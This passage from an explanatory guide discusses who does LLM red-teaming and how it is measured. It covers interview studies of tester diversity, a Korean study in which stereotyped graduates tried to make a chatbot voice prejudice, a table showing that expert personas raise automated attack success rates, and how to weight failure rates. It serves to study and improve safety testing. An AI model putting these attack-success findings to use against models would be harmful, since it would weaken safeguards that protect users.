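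Choosing combinations determines what testers look for, but not who the testers are. A team of 20 similar people can work through a perfect list of target groups and still overlook harms that members of those groups would recognise. *STAR* notes that very few red-teaming reports describe their testers' demographics, so readers usually can't check for this problem.

Interviews suggest that many red teams draw on a narrow range of people. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work. All were 35 or younger, 15 were men, and more than half had done this work for less than a year. Few used research on actual users to decide which harms to look for. Asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they gave vague and varied answers, from teenagers to "only consumers" of one shopping platform. One company recruited users to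 work alongside its professional testers, but it chose them for their skill at causing trouble rather than for being typical.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Many named coverage and diversity as goals, but those who reused a collection usually adopted its list of harms too. They then counted their prompts as diverse if the prompts covered every category on the list. One interviewee complained that a popular collection with more than 100 labelled harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Another team, choosing which stigmas to test, kept those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

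All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming language models. Most were academics and only three came from industry, so company teams may be more varied. Still, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that across the field, most testing is in English and most employees who do it know little about law, history, linguistics or ethics.

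A covering table has the same weakness, because it covers only the attributes somebody thought to list. If nobody on the team has considered that people ask medical questions on behalf of a parent, the table won't include that case. A team with money for 400 conversations might use 266 of them on the 19 profiles and leave the other 134 to people from different backgrounds, who can test whatever worries them.

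### Members of a stereotyped group as testers

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as inferior to those from prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

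Many of their ideas came from their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and heard that local parents wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, a preference an outsider might not have thought to test. But the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how many failures an ordinary team would have missed. Kim and colleagues do cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

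Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session. They also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group's standing, although their self-esteem as individuals didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. But many said the work gave them a sense of agency, and 14 wanted more time. The researchers took measurements immediately before and after the task, without a comparison group, so they can't tell how long the effects lasted or how much of the distress any demanding task would have caused.

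These effects appeared despite careful precautions. The researchers warned applicants about the content, turned away seven people who showed signs of possible trauma, watched for distress throughout, and let anyone stop at any time with full pay. They also provided a break with a breathing exercise, a debriefing and details of free counselling. A company that recruited people in the same way but without these protections would probably do more harm.

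A coverage plan recruits more people from small groups than a proportional plan would, so more of this burden falls on those groups. Such a plan also encourages a team to treat one member of a group as a stand-in for the rest. The 20 participants shared a stereotype, but all were between 19 and 38 and only five identified as men. A 55-year-old manager from the same universities might have tested for different things.

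### Can personas take their place?

Personas don't get distressed, and they cost almost nothing. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, tested whether they improve automated red-teaming, in which one language model rewrites test prompts and sends them to another. In some versions the first model wrote as an expert red-teamer, and in others as an everyday user. These are the averages for six target models:

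| Persona | Attacks that succeeded | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Everyday users invented by the model | 16.0% | 0.670 |
| Experts invented by the model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| A stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| A yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| The more successful of two fixed experts | 25.7% | 0.580 |

Invented everyday users mainly made the prompts more varied, while experts mainly made them more successful. Using one expert for every prompt gave the highest success rate but less variety than using no persona. A team that judged its method by success rate alone would choose that expert and keep testing from a single point of view.

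The variety score measures only how rarely the prompts repeat one another's words, so a hundred prompts that reveal the same failure in different vocabulary could score very well. To measure coverage, a team would have to count the combinations of users and harms that its prompts include. Deng and colleagues also caution that their personas are sometimes stereotypical and fall far short of real people's experience, which fits the audits of synthetic personas described earlier.

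They then asked 11 professionals to write their own personas. Ten based at least one on themselves, so a team that invents its own personas may end up with ones much like its members. But all 11 were surprised by prompts that the software wrote from their personas, and said they wouldn't have thought to test in those directions. A team testing a medical chatbot could use personas for the routine profiles in a covering table and keep the recruits' limited time for questions that depend on experience.

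### From a list of failures to a rate

A red team's results overstate the risk to the public because the team tests rare combinations far more often than they occur, and because its members are trying to make the model fail. Weighting can correct the first problem but not the second. In the Korean study, 52 of 82 attempts succeeded, but this doesn't mean that a chatbot insults 63% of the graduates who use it.

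To estimate a rate for the public, a team therefore needs ordinary requests, such as real messages from users who have agreed to share them. In this invented example, it runs 200 such requests from each of four groups:

| Group | Share of requests | Harmful answers | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.20 points |
| B | 4.5% | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.45 points |
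| C | 15% | 8 of 200 (4%) | 0.60 points |
| D | 80% | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0.80 points |

Of the 800 answers, 110 (13.8%) were harmful. Weighting each group's rate by its share of requests, as in poststratification, gives about 2.1%, so the unweighted figure is nearly seven times too high.

The weighted rate has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and nearly all of that comes from group D, where the estimate depends on just two harmful answers. Running 2,000 requests from group D instead of 200 would halve the margin. Extra requests from group A would barely change it, even though that group has by far the worst problem.

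The 19 profiles in a covering table can't be weighted this way, because they fill only 19 of the 4,096 cells and most users won't match any of them. If the team found group A by searching its earlier results, it should also estimate that group's rate from new requests, because the first estimate may be high partly by luck.

The team could then report: "About 2% of ordinary requests received a harmful answer (95% interval roughly 1% to 3%). In one group, which sends 0.5% of requests, the rate was 40%." It can separately list the failures its red-teamers provoked, with the number of attempts and a description of who made them.
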